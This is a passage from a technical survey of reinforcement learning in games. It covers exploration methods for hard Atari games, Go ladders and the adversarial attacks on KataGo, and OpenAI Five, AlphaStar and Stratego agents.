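Pitfall! is also difficult because random exploration brings many more penalties than rewards, so agents learn to do nothing (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019, *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*).

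### Rewarding novelty

One remedy is to reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar screens. Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures unfamiliarity with two networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The second learns to produce the same numbers from the screens the agent visits. Its error is small on familiar screens and large on new ones, and the agent receives this error as a bonus reward.

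The bonus comes from the network's error in predicting a fixed function of a screen the agent has already reached. The network doesn't predict what an action will lead to, so it isn't a transition model. A curiosity method that Pathak and colleagues published in 2017 does learn a transition model. It predicts features of the next screen from the current screen and the action, and rewards the agent where the prediction fails. However, the agent never uses this model to compare actions before choosing one.

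Bonuses of this kind fade as the agent gets used to a place, even if it still needs to pass through there to reach something new. Never Give Up, a 2020 agent, therefore adds an episodic memory of what it has seen in the current game. Badia and colleagues give its bonus as

r(bonus) = r(episodic) · min{max{α, 1}, 5}.

The episodic part of the bonus shrinks as the agent revisits similar screens within one game and recovers when a new game begins. It is multiplied by a factor α, which measures novelty over all of training using random network distillation. If the episodic part is 0.2 and α is 3, the bonus is 0.6. Once a room has become familiar and α has dropped below 1, the formula uses 1 instead, so the bonus is still 0.2. The agent therefore has a reason to cross known rooms again in every game.

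The agent trains a family of policies that give the bonus different weights, from strongly exploratory ones to one that plays for the score. It compares screens using features learned by predicting which action led from one screen to the next. This predictor is an *inverse* model, which needs both screens as input and so can't generate the second from the first.

### Going back to saved states

Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps an archive of the game states it has reached. It repeatedly picks one, restores the emulator to it and explores at random from there. Once it has found a high-scoring sequence of actions, a second phase trains a network to reproduce that performance when the game includes randomness.

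As in the earlier calculation, assume that half the actions are good enough at each of the 70 decisions to the key. Random attempts from the start would then take about 10^21 tries on average to reach it. If the agent can save its progress after every ten decisions, a random attempt completes one stretch of ten with probability 2^−10, or 1 in 1,024. The agent then needs about 7,200 short attempts on average to complete all seven stretches and reach the key.

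Restoring a saved state amounts to using a perfect transition model, because the agent can try one action, rewind and try another from the same situation. No player at a real console can do this. The finished policy network plays without restoring states, but it learned from discoveries that depended on restoring them. In a 2021 version, Ecoffet and colleagues also trained a policy to return to the chosen situation by playing, so the idea does not require rewinding.

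Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, had already used saved states in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. They took the states from recorded human play, so people had done the exploring.

Toromanoff and colleagues also object that Go-Explore trains in a game without randomness. An unmodified Atari game always responds identically to the same actions, so an agent can memorise a winning sequence without reacting to the screen. The usual safeguard is *sticky actions*, where the console repeats the previous action with 25% probability. Toromanoff and colleagues want sticky actions used in training as well as in testing, because this is closer to realistic tasks.

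### Agent57

Agent57 was the first agent to score above the human baseline in all 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. Badia and colleagues started from Never Give Up, which explored well but failed in other ways. In Surround, for example, Never Give Up played about as badly as a random policy, while R2D2 got the best possible score.

One of Agent57's three main changes was to use separate networks to estimate the game's reward and the novelty bonus, because a single network became unstable when the two differed greatly in size or frequency. Another was a controller that chooses one of 32 policies at the start of each game, each with its own weight for novelty and its own discount on future rewards. The controller favours policies that have recently scored well but keeps trying the others, so an agent can explore heavily in Montezuma's Revenge and hardly at all in an easier game.

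The third change was to train on longer stretches of play, which helped with delayed rewards. In Skiing, for example, the player goes downhill through a series of gates, and each missed gate adds a five-second penalty, but the whole reward comes at the end of the run. With Agent57's highest discount factor, 0.9999, a reward keeps 37% of its value over 10,000 decisions, or about 11 minutes of play. With a factor of 0.99, it falls to 37% in about seven seconds.

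Agent57 includes the novelty predictor and inverse model of Never Give Up, but no component that predicts the next state. It chooses actions using the values from its recurrent network, and its controller learns only from final scores. Its success shows that a single method without a transition model can learn to play all these games competently, but it needed an enormous amount of experience. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), which introduces a more data-efficient successor called MEME, lists Agent57's scores after 90 billion frames per game, equal to about 47 years of continuous play.

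### Is the human baseline too low?

The human baseline comes from testers who had about two hours with each game. Toromanoff and colleagues compared it with the world records for 58 games. On the usual scale, where the tester scores 100%, the median record is about 4,400% and the mean is 99,300%. Rainbow's median was about 200% on this scale, but only 4.2% when they set the records at 100% instead. Rainbow beat the record in two games.

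The choice of human baseline makes a large difference in Amidar, where the tester scored 1,720 and the record is 104,159. If random play counts as 0% and the human score as 100%, Agent57's score of 29,660 is 1,730% measured against the tester and 28% measured against the record.

Time limits complicate the comparison with record holders, who played for hours, because most evaluations stop an agent's game after 30 minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score depends mainly on how long it is allowed to play. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore removed the limit and ended a game early only if five minutes passed without reward. Under these conditions, with sticky actions, Rainbow's median score was 2.8% of the record, so the time limit explains little of the gap between agents and record holders.

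The human testers' scores also varied between studies. The 2013 paper used −3 for human play in Pong, but the reference table in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) gives 14.6. DQN's 232% in Pong would be about 115% if calculated with the later figure.

Badia and colleagues concede that the baseline may underestimate what people can do, but defend it as a test of "reasonable performance" across all the games. That defense is fair if the aim is to find games in which an agent has learned nothing, and they designed Agent57 to fix such failures. But it doesn't justify calling the agent superhuman. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) rejects that description and proposes the world records as the standard.

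Researchers have since begun counting the world records that agents break. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) counts the games in which an agent equals or beats the record. *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) applies this measure to LBC, a model-free agent trained on a billion frames per game. Among the first ten games alphabetically, LBC and Agent57 both beat the records for Alien, Assault and Battle Zone. LBC scored 999,999 in Asterix, one point short of the record, so that game does not count. In Asteroids it reached about a tenth of the record. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that LBC's mean score is above 10,000% of the usual human baseline, but that the agent is still far from the world records overall.

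### Play with ample data in 2025 and 2026

Strong model-free play no longer needs a large computing cluster. In *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, Clark, Evers and Hare (2025) added a form of memory that needs little computation to a DQN descendant and trained it for 200 million frames per game in less than a day on one desktop computer. The agent scored 52,444 in James Bond, where the human baseline is 303, and 0 in Montezuma's Revenge. MEME, another model-free agent, averaged 2,890 in Montezuma's Revenge after the same number of frames, so not all model-free agents fail at that game.

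Lintunen and Machado's agent Wayfarer, from October 2026, does better there. It learns its own skills, each a policy that runs for five decisions on average, and when to use them. To find useful skills, it learns which screens tend to follow one another closely in time, then practises moving between regions that are far apart by this measure. Seventy decisions are about 14 skills of average length, so if half the available skills were good enough at each choice, random selection would reach the key about once in 16,000 attempts.

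The table gives average scores after 200 million frames in five of the ten hard games tested. DreamerV3 learns a transition model and trains on play simulated with that model.

| Game | Random | Human | Rainbow | Wayfarer | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 40 | 4,187 | 1,829 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 160 | 34,418 | 26,287 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 0 | 1,619 | 0 |
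| Pitfall! | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −14,730 | −29,709 | −29,961 |

Across the ten games, Wayfarer roughly matched DreamerV3, so a learned model gave no clear advantage on these games. In Skiing, both did much worse than random play. The comparison uses only four or five runs per game, and Rainbow trained under somewhat easier conditions, without sticky actions.

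Lintunen and Machado describe Wayfarer as model-free, and it never generates a future screen. But its distance measure summarizes how the game's states connect, which is part of what a transition model would contain. They also suggest regarding the replay memory itself as a model, and learning from it as a kind of planning. On that view DQN also had a model, but it could return only transitions the agent had already experienced.

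## Ladders and other long forced sequences in Go (2014–2026)

In Go, one decision may depend on a forced sequence of dozens of moves. A player who misjudges the sequence can lose the game, whereas an agent in most Atari games can recover from a small mistake. A search-free Go network has to judge the outcome of such a sequence from the board position.

### How a ladder works

Adjacent stones of one colour form a chain and share their *liberties*, the empty points horizontally or vertically next to them. When the opponent fills the last liberty, they capture the whole chain and remove it from the board. A chain with only one liberty left is in *atari*, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move.

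In a *ladder*, one player keeps putting a fleeing chain in atari. The diagram shows the lower left of the board, with X for Black and O for White. The point (4,5) is in the fourth column and the fifth row from the bottom.

```
   Start                  After four moves each
7  . . . . . . . .     7  . . . . X . . .
6  . . . . . . . .     6  . . . X O O . .
5  . . X . . . . .     5  . . X O O X . .
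4  . . X O . . . .     4  . . X O X . . .
3  . . . X . . . .     3  . . . X . . . .
   1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8        1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
```

1. Black plays (5,4). White's stone has one liberty left, at (4,5), and White extends there.
2. The chain now has two liberties, (4,6) and (5,5). Black fills (4,6), and White extends to (5,5).
3. Black fills (6,5), and White extends to (5,6).
4. Black fills (5,7), and White extends to (6,6).

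Every two moves by each side shift the pattern one point up and one to the right. If the rest of the 19×19 board is empty, White's 29th move reaches the top edge at (18,19). White's chain then has only one liberty, the corner, and Black plays there to capture all 30 stones. The sequence takes 59 moves.

Now suppose White already has a stone at (16,16), a common opening move. On move 46 White extends to (15,16) and connects to that stone. The chain then has three liberties, so Black can't put it in atari with one move. White can next play (7,5), which puts the black stones at (6,5) and (7,6) both in atari, and Black has similar weaknesses all along the ladder. The stone at (16,16), 12 points away along the diagonal, turns a winning sequence for Black into a badly losing one.

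Strong players rarely play a ladder out because they see the result in advance. *Playing Go without Game Tree Search Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) notes that ladders appear mostly in low-level amateur games, although players at every level take them into account. Expert games used to train a network therefore contain many decisions that depend on ladders but few complete ladders.

### Why a single forward pass struggles

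Continuing a ladder is easy because the next move depends only on nearby stones, but deciding whether to start one is hard. Each step depends on the one before, so overlooking a single stone can reverse the result.

Most Go networks use 3×3 convolutions, which update the values at each point using that point and its eight neighbours. Information travels one point per layer, so it takes 18 layers to cross the board. In the example, the stone at (16,16) can't affect the values at (4,4) before the twelfth layer. The network also needs enough layers to work out how the stones along the way affect the ladder. A person can often take a shortcut by looking along the diagonal for stones in the path, and a network might learn to do the same, but moving a stone by one point can change the answer.

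Even a simple plan is risky if every move has to be right. A player who finds the correct move 99% of the time gets through 30 moves without an error only 74% of the time. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) built a position by hand in which Black is sure to win if it connects its separate groups whenever White tries to cut them apart. When KataGo, a leading open-source program, played itself from this position, Black lost 40% of the games. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo struggles because it has to carry out the plan without error over many moves.

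A ladder's search tree is long but narrow, since each side has only one sensible move at a time. MCTS adds one position per simulation, so it needs at least 59 simulations along this line to reach the capture. But if the network wrongly rates the first few positions as bad for Black, the search may use its simulations on other moves and never reach the capture.

### Ladder inputs and learned ladders

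Like Maddison and colleagues' network, AlphaGo's 2016 networks received precomputed information about ladders. One input marked moves that capture stones in a ladder, and another marked moves that escape one. The code that computes these inputs has to follow the ladder to its end, so it performs a small search.

AlphaGo Zero had no such inputs. Silver and colleagues were surprised that it understood ladders only "much later in training", although ladders are among the first things human players learn. They were describing the whole program, including its search, so search didn't make ladders easy to learn.

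ELF OpenGo, an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, also had trouble with ladders, although one version won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. According to Wang and colleagues, many programs make ladder errors. The errors are most common early in training and with little search, but they still occur with thousands of simulations per move.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested how well networks can predict the outcome of a ladder without search. They trained two ten-block networks on a million games between strong amateurs. One used only convolutions. In the other, three of the ten blocks were transformer blocks, which let information pass between any two points on the board in one step. They then froze both networks and trained an extra output on each to predict whether the attacked stones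 would escape.

On 166,500 new ladders, the extra output was right 59% of the time for the convolutional network and 80% for the mixed one. Ju and colleagues counted uncertain predictions as wrong, so the 59% isn't directly comparable with the 50% expected from guessing. The convolutional network had about 20 layers, just enough to carry information across the board, but that did not make it reliable. The test shows only what information the networks contained, not whether they use it to choose moves.

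KataGo's creator, David Wu, returned to hand-coded inputs, giving the network the results of ladders and each chain's number of liberties. Wang and colleagues write that this solved the ladder problem in KataGo. The inputs also sped up learning, but *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced KataGo, attributes only a small part of its efficiency gain to them. This solution works only for weaknesses that a programmer already knows about and can code for.

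### How strong KataGo is without search

Wang and colleagues estimated how strong KataGo's best network from 2022 was without search. On the KGS server, bots running a slightly weaker network ranked 31st to 35th, which is about the level of a top-100 European player.

Their other estimate, based on ratings, assumed that ELF OpenGo with 80,000 simulations per move was about 400 points stronger than the best human player. They then used games between programs to estimate a rating of about 2,738 for KataGo without search, compared with 3,845 for the top human. They conclude that the network played like a weak professional, although elsewhere in the paper they call it competitive with top professionals. The rating is approximate because ELF's 20 wins can't establish a 400-point lead over the best human, and part of the calculation extrapolates from shorter searches to longer ones.

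KataGo measures its search in *visits*, where one visit means evaluating only the current position, without search. With eight visits per move, the network's estimated rating rose to 3,063, which would place it among the world's top 500 players. With 512 visits it reached 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human. Part of the rating without search comes from the ladder inputs, because the network doesn't have to work out ladders itself.

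### Beating KataGo with weak play

Wang and colleagues trained other networks to beat KataGo. These *adversaries* played legal moves against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from their own side of each game. Their form of MCTS used KataGo's own policy network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the computer rules KataGo used, stones left on the board count as alive even if they could not avoid capture. The adversary left a few such stones in KataGo's territory, so the territory didn't count. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its final move, KataGo's value output always gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning.

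Searching two moves ahead, to the opponent's pass and the final score, could reveal this mistake. When KataGo used eight visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, but it was 88% if the adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly. A simple hand-written attack that played around the edge won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, but no hand-written attack worked well once KataGo used at least four visits. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while its move could still matter, and the trained adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

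An adversary trained against KataGo with this rule found another weakness. It builds a small group that looks doomed and lets KataGo surround it with a chain that joins up in a loop. The adversary then surrounds the loop from outside and captures it. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at 99% until just before the capture.

The table shows this cyclic adversary's results against the same KataGo network without the passing rule.

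| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The adversary was a weak player overall. It ranked around 17 kyu on KGS, a beginner's level, and lost to a novice on the research team. The team's Go expert learned the adversary's method from its games and used it without a computer to win 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap.

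### Why KataGo misjudges loops

Wu hypothesizes that the network passes information along a chain but cannot detect when that information has gone all the way round a loop. Suppose a chain has four liberties, and the network adds them up from stone to stone. It would count four on an open chain, but on a loop it might count the same four repeatedly and get eight or twelve. It would then rate the group as much safer than it is.

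Wang and colleagues tested whether the loop caused the error by comparing positions that differed by one or two stones. The change broke the loop but didn't affect which groups would live or what the best move was, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. A few groups of units in layer 26 also responded differently, and training against cyclic attacks changed the same units. This is good evidence that the network responds to the loop, but it doesn't show that the network counts liberties twice. Anyone proposing this hypothesis would also have to explain why the liberty counts KataGo receives as inputs don't correct the error.

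If Wu is right, the error starts with misjudging the current position. Counting a chain's liberties doesn't require predicting any moves, but a ladder's result depends on what happens many moves later. A network could therefore learn to read ladders perfectly and still misjudge a loop.

### What more search repairs

More search often helps against the cyclic attack. Wang and colleagues examined ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But further training made the adversary's traps harder to detect. KataGo's last chance to avoid defeat came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in games it lost with 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves before the capture in games it lost with 10 million. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after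 a billion visits.

Eight moves is short compared with the 59-move ladder, but there are many more possible sequences. With 200 legal moves in each position, an exhaustive search eight moves deep would cover about 2.6 × 10^18 of them. MCTS can examine only a tiny fraction of these, and if the network guiding it rates a threatened group as safe, the search may give few visits to the moves that would save it.

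Lookahead can solve the problem in principle, because an exhaustive search would find the capture. But the same network that made the mistake guides KataGo's search, so the search may repeat the mistake.

Exact solvers avoid this dependence by proving their answers. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes programs that determine whether a group can survive. They identify a zone outside which the opponent's moves can't change the result, and search only the moves inside it. The zone must be small enough to search but large enough to keep the proof valid, so the method suits local problems much better than whole games.

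### Attempts to remove the weakness

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started some of its training games, initially 0.08%, from positions with cyclic groups. By May 2023, the original adversary won 5.9% of games against the latest network playing without search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games when that network used 4,096 visits and 17.5% when it used 100,000.

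In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against later versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. In the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the second, they trained a new program that replaced convolutions with a vision transformer, in which distant points can exchange information directly. The table shows how often new cyclic adversaries won.

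| Network under attack | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

After nine rounds of training, KataGo with search beat nearly all the earlier adversaries, but not the newest one. A separately trained adversary, using less than 5% of the computation used for the defended network, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. The same adversary won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so more search was a good defence against it. The repeated training also made KataGo weaker in ordinary games, and the defended network lost 66% of them to the version it had started from.

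Another attack, which needed no loop, got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating a board position kept it from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but won less often as KataGo searched more.

The vision transformer's losses show that the slow spread of information through convolutions can't fully explain the cyclic weakness. Ju and colleagues did find that their mixed network lost to the original cyclic adversary in 24% of games, compared with 70% for the convolutional one. But they didn't train a new adversary against it, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack is fairly easy.

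An amateur can defend against these cyclic attacks by capturing the small group inside the loop in time. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo didn't learn this defense because it trained by playing itself. Both sides would have had the same blind spot, so neither would have learned to exploit it, even over the roughly 57 million games used to train the 2022 network. The researchers suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as the developers of AlphaStar did for the strategy game StarCraft II.

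## OpenAI Five and AlphaStar in long strategy games (2018–2019), and what came after

Go players see the whole board, but players of the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, and have to infer what the enemy is doing elsewhere. Dota 2 pits two teams of five against each other. Each player controls one hero, collects gold to strengthen it and helps the team attack the main building in the enemy base. A StarCraft II player builds an economy and an army, and may command hundreds of units at once.

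Both games also involve far more decisions than Go. A Dota 2 game lasts about 45 minutes, so an agent that acts 7.5 times a second makes about 20,000 decisions, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. In StarCraft, an agent makes thousands of decisions, each from about 10^26 possible commands, and the buildings it chooses early determine which units it can have later. Hidden information, huge numbers of possible actions and long games all make ordinary tree search difficult.

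Researchers had tried to make long-horizon problems manageable with hierarchical methods, in which an agent chooses a subgoal and then the actions that lead to it. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, found it surprising that neither OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, nor AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, needed such methods. Both systems used a policy network with memory to choose one low-level action at a time, without search.

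### OpenAI Five

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the training of a recurrent network with 159 million parameters. Five copies played as a team, each controlling one hero. At each step, a copy received about 16,000 numbers describing what a human player could see, and picked one of 8,000 to 80,000 actions, depending on the hero.

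The training method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is model-free. For each action it estimates the advantage A, which is how much better the game went than the network's value output had predicted. A positive advantage makes the action more probable and a negative one makes it less so. To keep one batch of games from changing the policy too much, PPO maximises the average of

min(q · A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

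where q is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps q within the stated limits. Suppose ε is 0.2 and an action with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10. Raising the probability above 0.12 then brings no further gain.

A win after 20,000 decisions is little evidence that any one of them was good, so the reward also counted events such as collecting resources and losing a hero. Berner and colleagues chose these signals using their own knowledge of Dota 2 and found them important for training. OpenAI Five used no human games, but its reward gave it some human knowledge, such as the value of resources.

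OpenAI reported in 2018 that OpenAI Five played 180 years' worth of games against itself every day. Berner and colleagues trained it for 180 days spread over ten months, which at that rate would come to more than 30,000 years of play. It played against its latest version in 80% of the games and an older version in the rest.

Berner and colleagues defined the horizon, a measure of how far ahead rewards counted, as H = T / (1 − γ), where T is the 0.133 seconds between decisions and γ is the discount factor. A factor of 0.9993 gives a horizon of about three minutes. When they trained a skilled agent further with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes, it won more games. Each update traced errors back through the network's memory for only 16 decisions, or about two seconds of play. Later rewards could affect the update only through the value estimates, which carry rewards back to earlier decisions as they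 do in DQN.

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, 2–0. They played a reduced version of Dota 2, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts decided which items OpenAI Five's heroes bought. OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with a typical human visual reaction time of about 250 milliseconds.

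Berner and colleagues then opened OpenAI Five to the public for four days to find out whether unusual play could beat it consistently. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Opponents had abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, some before play began, but its win rate without these is still 99.0%. Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human victories, so some must have won more than once, though they had little time in four days to develop a reliable method.

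### Reading OpenAI Five's memory

Raiman and colleagues tested whether OpenAI Five's internal state contained information about what it would do next. They trained small, separate networks to predict coming events from that state, such as the destruction of a tower or a hero's arrival in some part of the map. OpenAI Five's training didn't reward it for making these predictions.

The target for a decoder was γ^n, where n is the number of decisions until the event and γ is 1 − 1/900. If a tower will fall in 60 seconds, or 450 decisions, the target is about 0.61, and it rises towards 1 as the fall approaches. The target is close to zero for events that never happen or are very far off.

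In 1,000 self-play games, decoders trained on OpenAI Five's internal states from late in its training identified coming objectives earlier than decoders trained on states from the start of its training. Raiman and colleagues conclude that OpenAI Five planned 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In the first game against OG, a decoder identified the towers in the middle of the map as targets 55 seconds before OpenAI Five was about to destroy them. In the second game, a decoder predicted an attack on a tower, then stopped predicting it when an enemy hero arrived to defend the tower.

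The decoding results clearly show that the internal state held information about the future, but they are weaker evidence that it held a plan. An experienced spectator can often guess the next target from the heroes' positions, and Raiman and colleagues didn't compare their decoders with ones given only the visible game state. They also didn't alter the internal state to see whether the team would attack somewhere else.

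### AlphaStar and its league

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained a network on recorded human games to predict each player's next action from everything that player had seen so far. Imitation alone gave the network an average rating of 3,699 on Battle.net, the official game server, which placed it above 84% of human players.

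Vinyals and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, but kept the agents close to human play. They penalised an agent when its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. In part of the training, they also gave it a strategy from a human game, such as the order in which the player constructed buildings, and rewarded it for following that strategy. The table shows how much each use of human data contributed in a smaller experiment with one map and one type of army. For comparison, the game's own "very easy" bot rated 418 and its "elite" bot 603.

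| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

Without training on human games, the agent was weaker than the easiest bot. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent skilled with ground units will at first do worse if it tries building aircraft, because it hasn't learned to use them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of suitable actions needed to show that aircraft are worthwhile. Human players already knew this, and AlphaStar learned it from their games.

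Ordinary self-play has a further problem in StarCraft because strategies can beat one another in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors. An agent may learn paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, and forget how to handle rock. Vinyals and colleagues therefore trained a *league* of agents with different jobs:

- *Main agents* play one another and past members of the league, and meet the opponents that beat them most often more frequently.
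- *Main exploiters* play only the current main agents and look for weaknesses in them.
- *League exploiters* play all past members and look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

An exploiter is useful even if it can win only with a crude early attack, because the main agents then have to learn to stop that attack. In the smaller experiment, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The full league ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 different players.

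StarCraft has three races, Protoss, Terran and Zerg, each with its own units. AlphaStar used a separate network for each race and played anonymously on Battle.net. Its final ratings were 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. These ratings placed it in Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and above 99.8% of ranked players.

Earlier StarCraft programs often relied on inhuman speed. DeepMind limited AlphaStar (2019) to 22 actions every five seconds, including camera movements, and a professional player approved the restrictions. In a smaller experiment, loosening the limit made the agents weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suspect that these agents spent their training refining unit control at the expense of strategy. Speed is therefore an unlikely explanation for AlphaStar's rating, although its unit control was still excellent.

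### Did AlphaStar understand strategy?

Soon after the results appeared, the LessWrong forum essay *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* disputed that AlphaStar had learned the strategic part of the game. (RL is reinforcement learning, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities about as broad as a person's.) The essay praised AlphaStar's economy and control of units but called its play uncreative and not very responsive to what opponents did.

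The author's explanation is that AlphaStar has no representation of thoughts such as "if I do X, they could do Y, so I had better do something else". League training substitutes for such reasoning, because when one agent discovers Y, agents that play X start to lose and training moves them away from X. AlphaStar can therefore answer Y only if some agent in the league has tried it, and the author thought that covering all the strategies people consider would take an impossible amount of computation.

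The essay's main example is the Zerg network, which kept making early attacks that a prepared opponent could easily stop. The author inferred that the league's Zerg agents had never learned the late game, so its Terran and Protoss agents had never practised against late-game Zerg play. In another example, AlphaStar walled in its own new units with factories. Terran factories can fly out of the way, but AlphaStar destroyed one and immediately began rebuilding it in the same place.

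Some of the evidence changed in the LessWrong discussion of the essay. The author had written that AlphaStar almost never beat the very best players, but it then won an exhibition series 4–1 against Serral, the 2018 world champion. A commenter traced the walled-in units to a version from the middle of training. Another commenter had claimed that AlphaStar never scouted enemy buildings to see what was coming, but withdrew the claim after its developers showed examples on a broadcast. The developers agreed that scouting was one of its weaker skills.

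The game AlphaStar lost to Serral supports the essay better. Playing as Terran, AlphaStar built units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack, and kept building them while Serral's late-game units destroyed one army after another. A streamer who played AlphaStar at the same event won 7–3, and a commenter who watched the games thought the streamer had largely figured AlphaStar out by the end. Ten games is a small sample, but Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their anonymous ladder games didn't measure how well AlphaStar would do against someone who played it repeatedly.

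In the most substantial reply in the discussion, a commenter pointed out that AlphaGo Zero's policy network plays Go at about Fan Hui's level without search, even in positions that never occurred in training. He asked what separates this from causal reasoning, and suggested that StarCraft might just need a larger network than AlphaStar's, which had roughly 80 million parameters. Others objected that AlphaGo Zero's network had learned from a tree search, which examines dangerous replies that seldom come up in real games. The commenter answered that the search probably made training more stable and perhaps ten times faster, but that a network could learn the same things without it.

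*AI Finds A Way* (2026) responds to the charge that such agents aren't creative by collecting cases where reward-driven systems found strategies without human precedent. Several of its examples, such as AlphaGo and the poker program Libratus, used search, so they are weak evidence of what a policy network can do alone. AlphaStar did introduce a new practice, building more workers than it needed in case it lost some to raids. A commenter who followed a leading professional league found that no player had adopted the practice for this purpose in about 1,000 games over two years.

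AlphaStar kept building the wrong army for a whole game, which is good evidence that it couldn't work out an answer to an unfamiliar threat. But this doesn't show whether it had no causal model or a poor one that covered only familiar situations. If the essay is right that the training method is at fault, networks trained this way should keep losing to strong players who have time to study them.

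### Stratego without search

Stratego allows a more direct test because researchers have since compared the same network with and without search. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10×10 board and tries to capture the other's flag. Players take turns moving one piece. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, both players learn what the two are, and the weaker one leaves the board. An opponent can arrange their pieces in more than 10^33 ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues considered existing search methods impractical at that scale and built DeepNash, which used none (*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

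A Stratego player has to be unpredictable, since an opponent would soon learn to attack a flag that always stood in the same corner. DeepNash therefore aimed at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies, usually with some randomness, in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Plain self-play tends to circle around such a point. To damp the circling, Perolat and colleagues changed the reward for an action a to

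r − η · log(π(a) / π_ref(a)),

where π_ref is a fixed reference policy and η sets the strength of the penalty. (A matching term with the opposite sign applies to the opponent's actions.) With η = 0.2, a move that the reference policy plays half the time and the current policy plays 80% of the time loses about 0.09 of its reward. Once the policy settles, it becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In small games, the sequence provably converges to a Nash equilibrium.

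DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website and reached third place there. At each move it ran the policy network, and a further procedure removed very improbable moves and obvious mistakes. It never explicitly estimated what the opponent's hidden pieces were.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that this result overstates DeepNash's strength. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and those who remained didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but most of the highest-ranked players who played it beat it.

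### What search added

Sokota and colleagues built their own Stratego system, Ataraxos. Its policy network also learned by self-play without search, but Ataraxos searches before each move in a match:

1. A *belief network*, trained on self-play games in which the true pieces are on record, generates likely arrangements of the enemy's hidden pieces.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays on from these arrangements for up to 40 plies. The policy network chooses the moves for both sides.
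3. The value output rates the positions reached, and the program averages the ratings for each candidate.
4. The program shifts the policy's probabilities towards the moves with the best averages, with a penalty for departing far from the original policy, and draws its move from the result.

| Version of Ataraxos | Seconds per move | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network alone | 0.004 | 2,095 |
| Search, 10 plies and 200 playouts | 0.26 | 2,169 |
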